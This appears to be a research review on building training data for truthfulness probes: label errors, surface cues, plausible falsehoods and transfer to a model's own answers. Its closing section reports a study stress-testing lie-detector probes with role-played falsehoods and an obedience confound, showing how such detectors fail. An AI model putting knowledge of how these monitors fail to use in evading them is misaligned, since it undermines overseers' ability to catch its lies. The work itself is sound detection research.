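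For example, with 100 noisy dimensions and 100 correctly labelled training statements, the formula gives an accuracy of 92%. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, accuracy falls to about 90%. If 10% of the test labels are wrong as well, the measured accuracy is 82%. Most of the drop in measured accuracy comes from errors in the test labels, so a researcher who can verify only some of the labels should start with the test set.

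Wrong training labels may harm other probes more. An unregularised logistic regression probe with more weights than training statements can fit every wrong label, so wrong labels are another reason to penalise large weights.

### Why systematic errors do not average out

In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5 mini's mistakes were mostly rejections of correct answers. It rejected 83 of the 980 answers that people had marked correct, but accepted only 4 of the 873 they had marked incorrect. The correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incomplete. A training set with such labels would have too many hedged statements in the false class.

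Suppose hedging a statement shifts its activations by a vector $h$, and the share of hedged statements is higher by $q$ among those labelled false. Leaving aside the loss of signal from wrong labels, half the difference between the class means is

$$w = \mu - \frac{q}{2}h + \varepsilon.$$

More data reduces $\varepsilon$ but leaves the middle term unchanged. If $h$ is perpendicular to the line between the true and false centres and as long as the distance between them, hedging a statement moves its score a fraction $q$ of the way from the true average to the false one. With $q = 0.2$, the score moves a fifth of the way whether the training set has 200 or 200,000 statements.

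Labelling the test set with the same model hides the problem, because a probe that has learned to treat hedging as a sign of falsehood will agree with those labels more often. Reusing a machine-labelled dataset can spread such errors to other studies. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the kind of Claude-labelled data that Obeso and colleagues produced. Replacing a linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on one set of long answers. Some of that gain could come from the network learning Claude's tendency to flag correct phrases, and only a human-labelled test set could rule this out. Their results table also gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, so one of the columns is probably a mistake.

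A written rule can prevent some systematic errors. Under the guidelines in *Halluscoring 2026*, annotators should distinguish a false claim presented as fact from a wrong answer that admits uncertainty. For a truthfulness dataset, the rule might be to ignore hedges and judge only the claim.

### Surface cues

Correct labels do not guarantee a good training set. If the generator writes true and false statements in response to separate requests, one class may be longer, more cautious or more specific than the other. Suppose false statements average two words more than true ones, and length has a standard deviation of four words in each class. Ranking statements by length alone would then give an AUROC of 0.64.

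Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the content of the answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* describes asking two instruction-tuned models for longer, structured answers. The share of answers that GPT-5 mini judged false fell from 84% to 12% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 73% to 15% for Llama-3.3-70B. If a researcher mixed answers to the old and new prompts, a probe could do well by detecting which prompt produced each answer.

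The same problem can arise when true statements come from people and false ones from a model, as in some of Liu and colleagues' datasets. Making each false statement by slightly editing a true one removes most differences in length and style. It does not make the two equally plausible, so the training set still needs negated statements.

### Absurd falsehoods

A language model prompted for a false statement may write one that no reader could believe. A probe can then separate true statements from false ones by detecting absurdity, and its accuracy may level off at a high value after a few labelled examples even though it cannot recognise a subtle error.

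Curated data can have this problem too. In one of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements, the whale has a tubular snout and is good at digging up termites, because the description came from a random row of the animals table. A similar replacement is better, such as another country on the same continent or a date a few years off.

Subtle errors are harder to detect, as Claude's score of 81% on planted mistakes shows. However, a researcher who knows which detail the generator changed only has to check that the original statement was true and that the new detail makes it false.

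### Repetition

A thousand generated statements may contain far fewer than a thousand ideas. If each idea appears $m$ times and the errors of its copies have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ statements are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 ideas, five versions of each and a correlation of 0.8, a set of 1,000 statements is worth about 240.

Filtering out exact duplicates is not enough, since Tyagi and Heimersheim did that with their generated spam and still found very similar emails. Comparing embeddings would catch more of these near-duplicates, and giving the generator a list of subjects to write about should prevent many of them.

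### The generator's own misconceptions

A language model that has learned a popular misconception may write it as a true statement. GPT-3 wrote that camels store water in their humps, and the workers who labelled CommonClaim accepted this as true. Having two people check each statement doesn't help if both believe the myth, so the estimate that only 1% of agreed labels are wrong is optimistic. A second language model might well repeat the myth, because models are trained on much of the same text.

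The wrong label's effect on the probe depends on the target model. If the model's activations also represent the camel statement as true, the label matches them and barely changes the probe's direction. But if the test set contains the same mistake, the probe would be scored as correct for classifying the myth as true. Looking up each claim in a reliable source would catch the error, and a few well-known myths with correct labels would make a useful separate test.

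### Statements the target model has never met

The model that writes the statements may have learned facts that the smaller model being probed did not, so even a verified label may not match the probed model's activations. A simple way to leave out the most obscure subjects is to check word frequency. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad excluded any medicine or disease whose name never appears in several large collections of text.

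For short trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers from the target model and kept only the questions it answered correctly all five times or never. This filter removes most questions the model is unsure about. A question it answers correctly half the time has a 6% chance of passing, and one it answers correctly 90% of the time has a 59% chance.

Because all the correct answers come from questions the model reliably gets right, and all the wrong ones from questions it reliably gets wrong, a probe might learn to recognise familiar subjects instead of correct answers. Including both a true and a false statement about every known fact avoids this.

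Asking the target whether each statement is true can bias the filter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models often favoured one label when asked this. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often, so keeping only the statements it classified correctly would remove more true statements than false ones. An open question, such as which country a city is in, avoids this problem.

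Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names for their "neither" class with a program that learns which short letter sequences tend to follow each other in real names, then strings sequences together into new names. It produced 500 city names. A check against a geographical database reduced these to 310, and Google searches reduced them to 219, so more than half of the invented names were the same as real ones or too close to them. The finished city dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 in the "neither" class.

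They then tested probes trained only on true and false statements, including a mass-mean probe, across 16 target models. These probes could abstain when a statement's score did not clearly fit either class, but they often confidently classified statements about invented places, medicines and words as true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better. A two-class probe's score may therefore be very weak evidence of whether a statement about an unfamiliar subject is true.

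Invented names are an imperfect substitute for real facts that a model has not learned, because a probe could learn to recognise their odd spelling. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their "neither" statements need further validation, and they suggest trying facts more recent than the model's training data.

CommonClaim uses the "neither" label differently. Workers gave it to the statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived, because they did not consider this common knowledge. The statement is true, and most language models have probably learned it. Combining the two datasets' "neither" classes would therefore teach a probe to group some facts the target model has learned with invented ones.

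### Cheap checks before training

A text-only classifier, like the word-based one that Wu and Wei used on safety datasets, can reveal surface cues. It has little factual knowledge, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 on facts it has not seen suggests that the wording predicts the label. The words with the largest weights then show what to rebalance.

Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar comparison using BERT, an older and smaller language model. A classifier trained on BERT's embeddings of statements about the other five topics labelled 53% of the 612 scientific facts correctly, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the statements about those five topics came from tables, so the comparison could not detect cues that appear only in ChatGPT's writing. A text-only classifier can find those cues only if it trains on some of the generated statements.

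To check for cues that are harder to see, a researcher can test the probe on statements about the same topics written by a second language model, ideally from a different developer. If the new statements are equally difficult and correctly labelled, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the probe learned the style of the model that wrote its training statements.

The same idea applies to labellers. When Obeso and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4's test labels with Claude Opus 4's, their probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. The small change is mildly reassuring, but the two Claude models could easily make the same mistakes, and similar AUROCs do not show how often their labels agreed.

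Checking a random sample by hand gives a direct estimate of the error rate. If a person finds 10 wrong labels among 200, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. If they find none among 100, the rate could still be as high as 3%. The sample should include plenty of statements with each label. About 9% of GPT-5 mini's "incorrect" labels were wrong, but only 0.4% of its "correct" labels were, so checking only the "correct" labels would have missed almost every error.

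If the errors are random and equally common in both classes, the estimated rate can also be used to correct a measured accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - e}{1-2e}$$

In *CrossHallu*, GPT-4o's labels differed from human labels on 8.9% of the 180 checked items (95% interval 5.0% to 13.3%). If GPT-4o was wrong every time they differed, a probe that scored 87% on its labels would have a true accuracy of about 95%, but the interval for the error rate allows a true accuracy anywhere from 91% to 100%. Checking 1,000 items instead would narrow that range to about 93% to 97%.

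## Training on one source of statements and testing on another

The cleanest test would be to train one truthfulness probe on generated statements and another on the same number of curated ones, then compare them on a shared test set. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The nearest equivalents used probes for properties other than truthfulness. Checkervarty's probes levelled off at lower performance on generated conversations than on real ones, and Tyagi and Heimersheim's generated emails helped a spam probe only in moderate numbers.

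Researchers have trained truthfulness probes on statements from one source and tested them on statements from another, usually without matching the dataset sizes. A failure in such an experiment is hard to interpret because the probe may have learned something other than truth from the training statements, the test statements may be mislabelled, or the target model's activations may not separate truth from falsehood for those statements.

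### Three things called "generated"

Researchers apply the word "generated" to three kinds of data, each of which causes a probe different trouble.

A language model writes statements to order when it is given a request such as "write a false statement about rivers". The model usually has the correct fact available and departs from it because the request calls for a false statement. The scientific-fact statements that ChatGPT generated for Azaria and Mitchell's 6,084-statement True-False dataset are an example.

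Some datasets take their questions and correct answers from people or an existing benchmark, and use a language model to write the wrong answers. A probe can then score well by recognising the model's style, because the model wrote only the wrong answers.

The target model's own wrong answers to questions can serve as false statements. The same model writes the correct and incorrect answers, so most differences in style disappear. But the model gave the wrong answer because that answer was probable, so its activations may be similar for mistakes and facts.

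Cheap training data will mostly consist of statements written on request, but a developer who wants to catch errors in a deployed model needs a probe that works on the model's own mistakes.

### From tables to sentences that a model wrote

In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with the original code. They trained 20 probes at each of five layers, each time leaving one of the six topics out of the training data and testing on it. The probe, called SAPLMA in the original study, is a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that takes the activations at a statement's last token as input. On Llama-2-7B, the probes at layer 16 labelled 82.8% of statements correctly, compared with 83.0% in the original study. On OPT-6.7b, the best layer was layer 20, where the probes labelled 71.1% correctly,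 compared with 71.0% in the original.

In one of these six tests, where the missing topic was scientific facts, the probe trained only on curated statements built from tables and was tested on 612 statements written by ChatGPT. On Llama-2-7B, it labelled 81% of them correctly, compared with an average of 83% on the five table-based topics. The probe cannot have relied on ChatGPT's style, because its training data contained none of ChatGPT's writing. Curated training data therefore transferred well to generated statements, at least after two people had checked them. The study did not include the opposite test, training on ChatGPT's facts alone and testing on the table-based statements, which would be better evidence of whether generated statements can replace curated ones.

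The sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote were harder for the probes to classify. Azaria and Mitchell gave the model true statements and let it write the sentence after each one, and three people labelled the results. The table compares the reproduced probes' results on the curated topics with results from the same layers on OPT's 245 sentences.

| OPT layer | Accuracy, curated topics | Accuracy, OPT's sentences | AUROC, OPT's sentences | Accuracy with a new cut-off | New cut-off |
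|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66% | 56% | 0.68 | 65% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 71% | 60% | 0.72 | 67% | 0.89 |
| 24 | 69% | 62% | 0.75 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 28 | 66% | 64% | 0.77 | 72% | 0.83 |
| Last | 64% | 64% | 0.77 | 73% | 0.89 |

On OPT, the loss ranges from nothing at the last layer to 11 percentage points at layer 20. Comparing the 64% in the last row with the 83% for Llama 2 would exaggerate the loss, because the two figures are for different target models. A researcher who chose the layer that did best on the curated topics would have picked layer 20, which was one of the worst on OPT's sentences.

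As in the original study, the probe still partly ranks OPT's true sentences above its false ones, but the usual cut-off of 0.5 no longer works well because the looser style raises the scores of both. The effect can be estimated roughly with the Gaussian assumptions used earlier. An AUROC of 0.77 would allow an accuracy of 70% with the best cut-off, close to the 73% that Servedio and colleagues measured. An accuracy of 64% would mean that the old cut-off is about 0.9 standard deviations too low. With equal numbers of true and false sentences, the probe would then accept 92% of the true ones but reject only 36% of the false ones. It would be nearly useless for flagging false sentences, even though its scores still contain a fair amount of information.

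A better cut-off would not change how the probe ranks sentences. An AUROC of 0.77 means that in almost a quarter of all pairs of one true and one false sentence, the probe scores the false one higher. The cut-off was misplaced because the training data contained only short, rigid sentences. The ranking errors could come from the training data or from OPT, a weak model whose activations gave only 71% accuracy even on simple facts.

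### Falsehoods as plausible as the truth

Servedio and colleagues suspected that the True-False dataset was too easy, since random substitution produces statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." They therefore rebuilt five of its topics so that the false statements were about as plausible as the true ones. They measured plausibility by perplexity, which is low when a language model gives a text a high probability. For each true statement, they did the following:

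1. They put every other value from the table into the same template and computed the target model's perplexity for each version.
2. They dropped the fact unless the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, on the grounds that the target model had probably not learned it.
3. They kept only false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one.
4. They drew one of these at random, favouring the more plausible.

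The original false statement gave the symbol for tantalum (Ta) as Cs, and the new one gave it as Tm. The new dataset has about 1,600 statements for each target model. It is still curated, since every value comes from a table and the language model only helps choose among them.

Probes at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B were right 83% of the time on the original versions of these five topics, and probes with the same training data were right 74% of the time on the new versions. Accuracy fell from 79% to 58% on animals, but only from 92% to 89% on cities. For OPT at layer 20, the average fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy fell even though the new dataset left out facts that the models had probably not learned, which should have made it easier.

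Training on the plausible falsehoods raised accuracy on the new dataset only slightly for Llama 2, from 74% to 77% at layer 16, and lowered it slightly for OPT, from 65% to 64% at layer 20. At Llama 2's later layers, it lowered accuracy by up to 7 points. The new training sets were less than a third the size of the old ones, so training on the plausible falsehoods might have shown a clearer advantage if the sets had been the same size.

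Absurd falsehoods therefore did more harm in the test set than in the training set. On Llama 2, testing on them overstated the probes' accuracy by about 9 points, but probes trained on them still learned most of what they needed. The 77% accuracy is also decent evidence that the activations contain information about more than plausibility. In the new dataset, false statements often had a lower perplexity than true ones, so a probe that only detected plausible text should have done no better than guessing.

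### The target model's own answers

Servedio and colleagues then tested the probes on answers written by the target models. They took quiz questions from TriviaQA, gave each model ten worked examples in full sentences, and sampled ten answers to every question. They used GPT-4o mini to compare each answer with the reference answer, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This gave roughly 5,000 statements per model. Llama 2, for example, wrote both "Guinevere was married to Arthur" and "Lancelot was married to Guinevere".

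The questions came from 14 quiz websites. The researchers trained probes on answers to questions from 13 of the sites and tested them on answers to questions from the other. The best average accuracy was 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT. Choosing a new cut-off had helped with OPT's free-running sentences but did not help here, so the probes' scores ranked true and false answers poorly.

They also trained probes on the True-False dataset and tested them on the same answers, which is the closest thing to a direct comparison between curated statements and model-generated text. The tests covered TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and five topics from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table gives accuracy at layer 16 for Llama 2 and layer 20 for OPT, the layers that worked best on the True-False dataset.

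| Test answers | Target model | Trained on the model's own answers | Trained on True-False |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, five of the 14 sites | Llama 2 | 60% | 60% |
| TriviaQA, all sites | OPT | 58% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 | 52% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA | OPT | 52% | 50% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 2 | 53% | 56% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | OPT | 51% | 59% |

On TriviaQA, where both training sets had several thousand statements, the source made almost no difference. On SQuAD, probes trained on the curated statements did better, but there were about 6,000 curated statements, compared with at most 760 answers from Llama 2 and 421 from OPT. The SQuAD results cannot show which source is better because the training sets differed so much in size.

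The TriviaQA rows are also weaker evidence than they look, because every probe scores close to chance, so a good training set and a bad one get nearly the same score. The rows do show that the mismatch between training and test data cannot be the main reason for the low scores, because probes trained on the same model's answers to the same sort of question did no better than probes trained only on statements about cities, animals and chemical elements.

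Wrong labels are not enough to explain the scores either. A probe with a true accuracy of 95% would score 59% only if about 40% of GPT-4o mini's labels were wrong. That error rate seems very unlikely, since the model had a reference answer for every question, though Servedio and colleagues say that a more thorough check by people would be worthwhile.

The way they chose the questions probably matters more. A model that gives the right answer five times in ten has no settled answer, and its activations may contain little that distinguishes the correct answer from the others. Obeso and colleagues used nearly the opposite filter, keeping only questions that their target model always or never answered correctly. Real users ask both kinds of question, so the difficulty of catching a model's mistakes in practice lies somewhere between what these two sets of questions would suggest.

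Some of the published examples show that wording also affects the scores. A probe gave 0.79 to the true statement "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk", but only 0.49 to a sentence with the same meaning that mentioned the milk first. It gave a higher score, 0.85, to the false statement that the cheese is made from cow's milk. In another case, it classified all three dates for South Korea's first Grand Prix as false, although it gave the correct date the highest score.

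The problem here comes mainly from combining two weak models, Llama 2 (2023) and OPT (2022), with questions they answered inconsistently. Servedio and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might do better.

### Why a mistake can look like a fact

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for why a model's own mistakes are hard to detect. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" together may write, correctly, that Obama worked in Chicago. The same association may also lead it to write, falsely, that he was born there.

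The researchers turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each sentence again with attention to the subject's name blocked, so that information about the subject could not reach the later words, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called a mistake associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, because the mistake then depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They called the other mistakes unassociated.

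For Llama-3-8B, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones. Detection methods separated unassociated mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROC for associated mistakes was only about 0.48 to 0.69.

A test set that mixes the two kinds of mistake can hide this weakness. AUROC is an average over pairs, so each kind counts in proportion to its share. If a detector scored 0.90 on unassociated mistakes and 0.60 on associated ones, its AUROC on all of Llama's mistakes would be 0.85, because only 16% of them were associated. That share depends on the subjects. Cheang and colleagues measured fame by Wikipedia page views. Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated mistakes and 1% were associated ones. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, so almost three in ten mistakes were associated.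 A benchmark full of obscure people will therefore overstate how well a detector works on the subjects that users mostly ask about.

The result follows partly from the definition, because mistakes chosen for depending on the subject as strongly as a typical correct answer does will resemble correct answers internally. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention pathway they used for sorting. But they also altered the activations at the subject's name and at the end of the sentence, and in both places the associated mistakes again behaved like correct answers.

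The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed would cause the same difficulty. If the model predicts the wrong attribute, that prediction cancels the attribute in the mistaken statement, and the statement looks true.

Most false statements in curated datasets, and most that a well-informed language model writes on request, contradict something the target model would recall correctly. A probe trained on them can learn to detect that contradiction. But if the target model has learned a wrong association, there is no contradiction to detect, and adding more labelled statements, whether curated or generated, will not create one. Catching such errors probably requires a source outside the model, such as a web search.

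### A "synthetic" benchmark that no model wrote

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) appears at first to show that generated statements are much easier to classify than natural ones. Aiersilan trained linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using up to 400 items from each of four benchmarks, and tested each probe on held-out items from the same benchmark. Each range below covers the three models, using the best layer for each.

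| Benchmark | Where the false answers come from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer options supplied with the benchmark | 0.90–0.92 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia refutes | 0.92–0.96 |
| HaluEval | GPT-style models | 0.997–0.998 |
| "Synthetic" | Substitutions from lists of facts | 0.998–1.00 |

A program, not a language model, built the synthetic benchmark from lists of 30 capitals, 20 chemical symbols, 20 literary works and 8 planets. It made each false version by swapping in a wrong answer ("The capital of France is Berlin"). The benchmark therefore counts here as a small curated dataset, and the near-perfect score on it is evidence that famous facts in fixed templates are easy for a probe to classify.

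The score may not even show that much. The lists contain 78 facts, and each supplies one true and one false item, which makes 156. The benchmark has 400 items, so many must be repeats unless it was built differently from its description. If the program spread the repeats evenly and then assigned 70% of the items to training at random, about five in six test items would have an exact copy in the training set. A probe could then score well by fitting the individual sentences. Keeping all items based on the same fact on the same side of the split would show whether the score depends on these repeats.

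HaluEval is the one benchmark in this set that contains generated text. It supplies a passage, a question, a correct answer and a false answer written by a GPT-style model. The probes separated the correct and false answers almost perfectly. This could be because a model easily detects an answer that the passage does not support, or because the false answers have a recognisable style.

Aiersilan also measured how evenly the last token's attention spreads over the earlier tokens, and the result makes the second explanation worth checking. In the first layer alone, this single number separated HaluEval's true and false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But a longer answer also gives attention more tokens to spread over, so a difference in length could have much the same effect. A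 text-only classifier would show how much of the 0.998 is unrelated to truth.

In this study, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on TruthfulQA's own answer options, but in Servedio and colleagues' study they were only about 52% accurate on answers that Llama 2 and OPT had written to questions from the same benchmark. The target models differ, and Servedio and colleagues kept only questions to which their models gave varying answers. Even so, the gap is too large for a score on supplied answers to serve as an estimate of how well a probe will catch a model's own errors.

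### Typos, word order and translation

A statement's form can matter as well as its origin. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in ways that should preserve their meaning and tested whether the activations still separated true from false. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, reversed the clause order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their labels. They did not test free paraphrases, because paraphrasing is hard to automate without changing the meaning.

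They trained and tested their probes on the altered statements, so a low score cannot come from a mismatch between training and test data, as it could in most of the experiments above. They ran more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families, using the True-False dataset, TruthfulQA and two sets of exam questions.

On the original True-False statements, AUROC was at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell as the alterations made the statements less like ordinary text, which Haller and colleagues measured using perplexity. AUROC fell in the same way for linear probes, for SAPLMA's neural network and for asking the model whether a statement was true. This held across the datasets and model families, though AUROC barely fell for Gemma-3-4B and fell fastest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Translation lowered AUROC more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest.

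The model's lack of knowledge does not explain the decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only exam questions that the model had answered correctly, AUROC was higher throughout but fell at about the same rate. AUROC was also no more stable on topics with lower perplexity, which presumably appeared more often in the model's training data.

This seems to contradict Servedio and colleagues, whose probes did worse on statements with lower perplexity. But Haller and colleagues raised the perplexity of both true and false statements by making them look odd, whereas Servedio and colleagues lowered the perplexity of false statements until it no longer distinguished them from true ones.

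Haller and colleagues attribute the decline to the target model. That is probably right for translation and word order, although a mistranslation can make a true statement false. It is less clear for heavy typing errors, which can make a city's name unrecognizable. Some of the decline may therefore come from damaged test statements. Having people judge a sample of the altered statements would help to separate the two causes.

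Negation had almost no effect on the neural-network probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that earlier failures on the word "not" came from the trained probes, not from the activations. Their result shows that the activations separate true from false negated statements, but the direction may differ from the one for plain statements, because each probe could learn a new one.

These results are a reason to include in the training data the kinds of text the probe will be used on, and to expect lower accuracy on that text even so. Language models usually write fluent, correctly spelled sentences, and curated templates produce them too, so neither source prepares a probe for hastily written or foreign-language text unless the researcher deliberately includes some.

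### Lie detectors and role-play

A model can also state falsehoods because it has been instructed to play a character who believes them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on such statements. All eight are linear and they differ most in their training data, so the study is close to a comparison of training sets.

The researchers wrote short prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They asked each character roughly 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts, and asked the ordinary assistant the same questions. One researcher reviewed the answers by hand, which left 8,916 from three models. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant said, even when it fit the character.

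In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, which was a character's prompt for false answers and the assistant's for true ones. This test is too easy, because the prompt alone reveals the label. In the second test, both answers followed the character's prompt, so the probe had to rely on the answer itself.

They also looked for properties that a probe might detect in place of truth. One test checks whether the probe detects obedience instead. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks obedient wrong answers as more honest than correct answers that break the rule. The table gives the results of all three tests on Llama-3.3-70B for six of the earlier probes and the researchers' own.

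| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements about cities and translations, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or to tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Honest and dishonest answers about cities, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
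| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies to shared prompts | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of these failures come from the training sets rather than the target model. The new probe is also linear and reads the same model's activations, yet it separates the answers almost perfectly, so the activations do contain the information. Whether a training set was generated or curated does not fully explain the results. The probe trained on curated statements about cities did well in the second test but badly on obedience, and the probe trained on the model's own honest and dishonest answers failed both.

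On one target model, size made little difference once a training set was of reasonable quality. In the second test, the probe trained on the 129,776 replies scored 0.90, and the one trained on the far smaller set of template statements scored 0.89. The results were not this close on the other target models. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on the large set scored 0.96 and the one trained on template statements scored 0.22.

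The new probe's training data differ from the template statements mainly by an added set of examples. In these, the prompt orders the model to answer "No" whatever the question, and then asks something like "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" Both "Yes" and "No" appear as answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest. The false answer is now both the obedient one and the more probable one, so the probe cannot use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. The results were practically the same when the researchers built these examples only from the cities and translations already in the training set, so the improvement required a new template but no new facts or further checking.

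Changing which token the probe read also produced a large gain, without any new training examples. In the second test, a probe that read the last token of each statement had an AUROC of 0.61. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn raised this to 0.90 with the same statements.

The new probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, since its training data target that weakness. The role-play scores are better evidence because the training data contain no role-play. However, on Gemma 3 27B, the probe's AUROC in the second test averaged 0.90 but was only 0.69 for the wizard, whose questions include whether a winged horse is a living animal.

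Passing tests of this kind also does not guarantee that a probe tracks truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience, with probability, or with the beliefs of a character described in the prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But its AUROC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so it must have relied on some other property, which nobody has yet identified.
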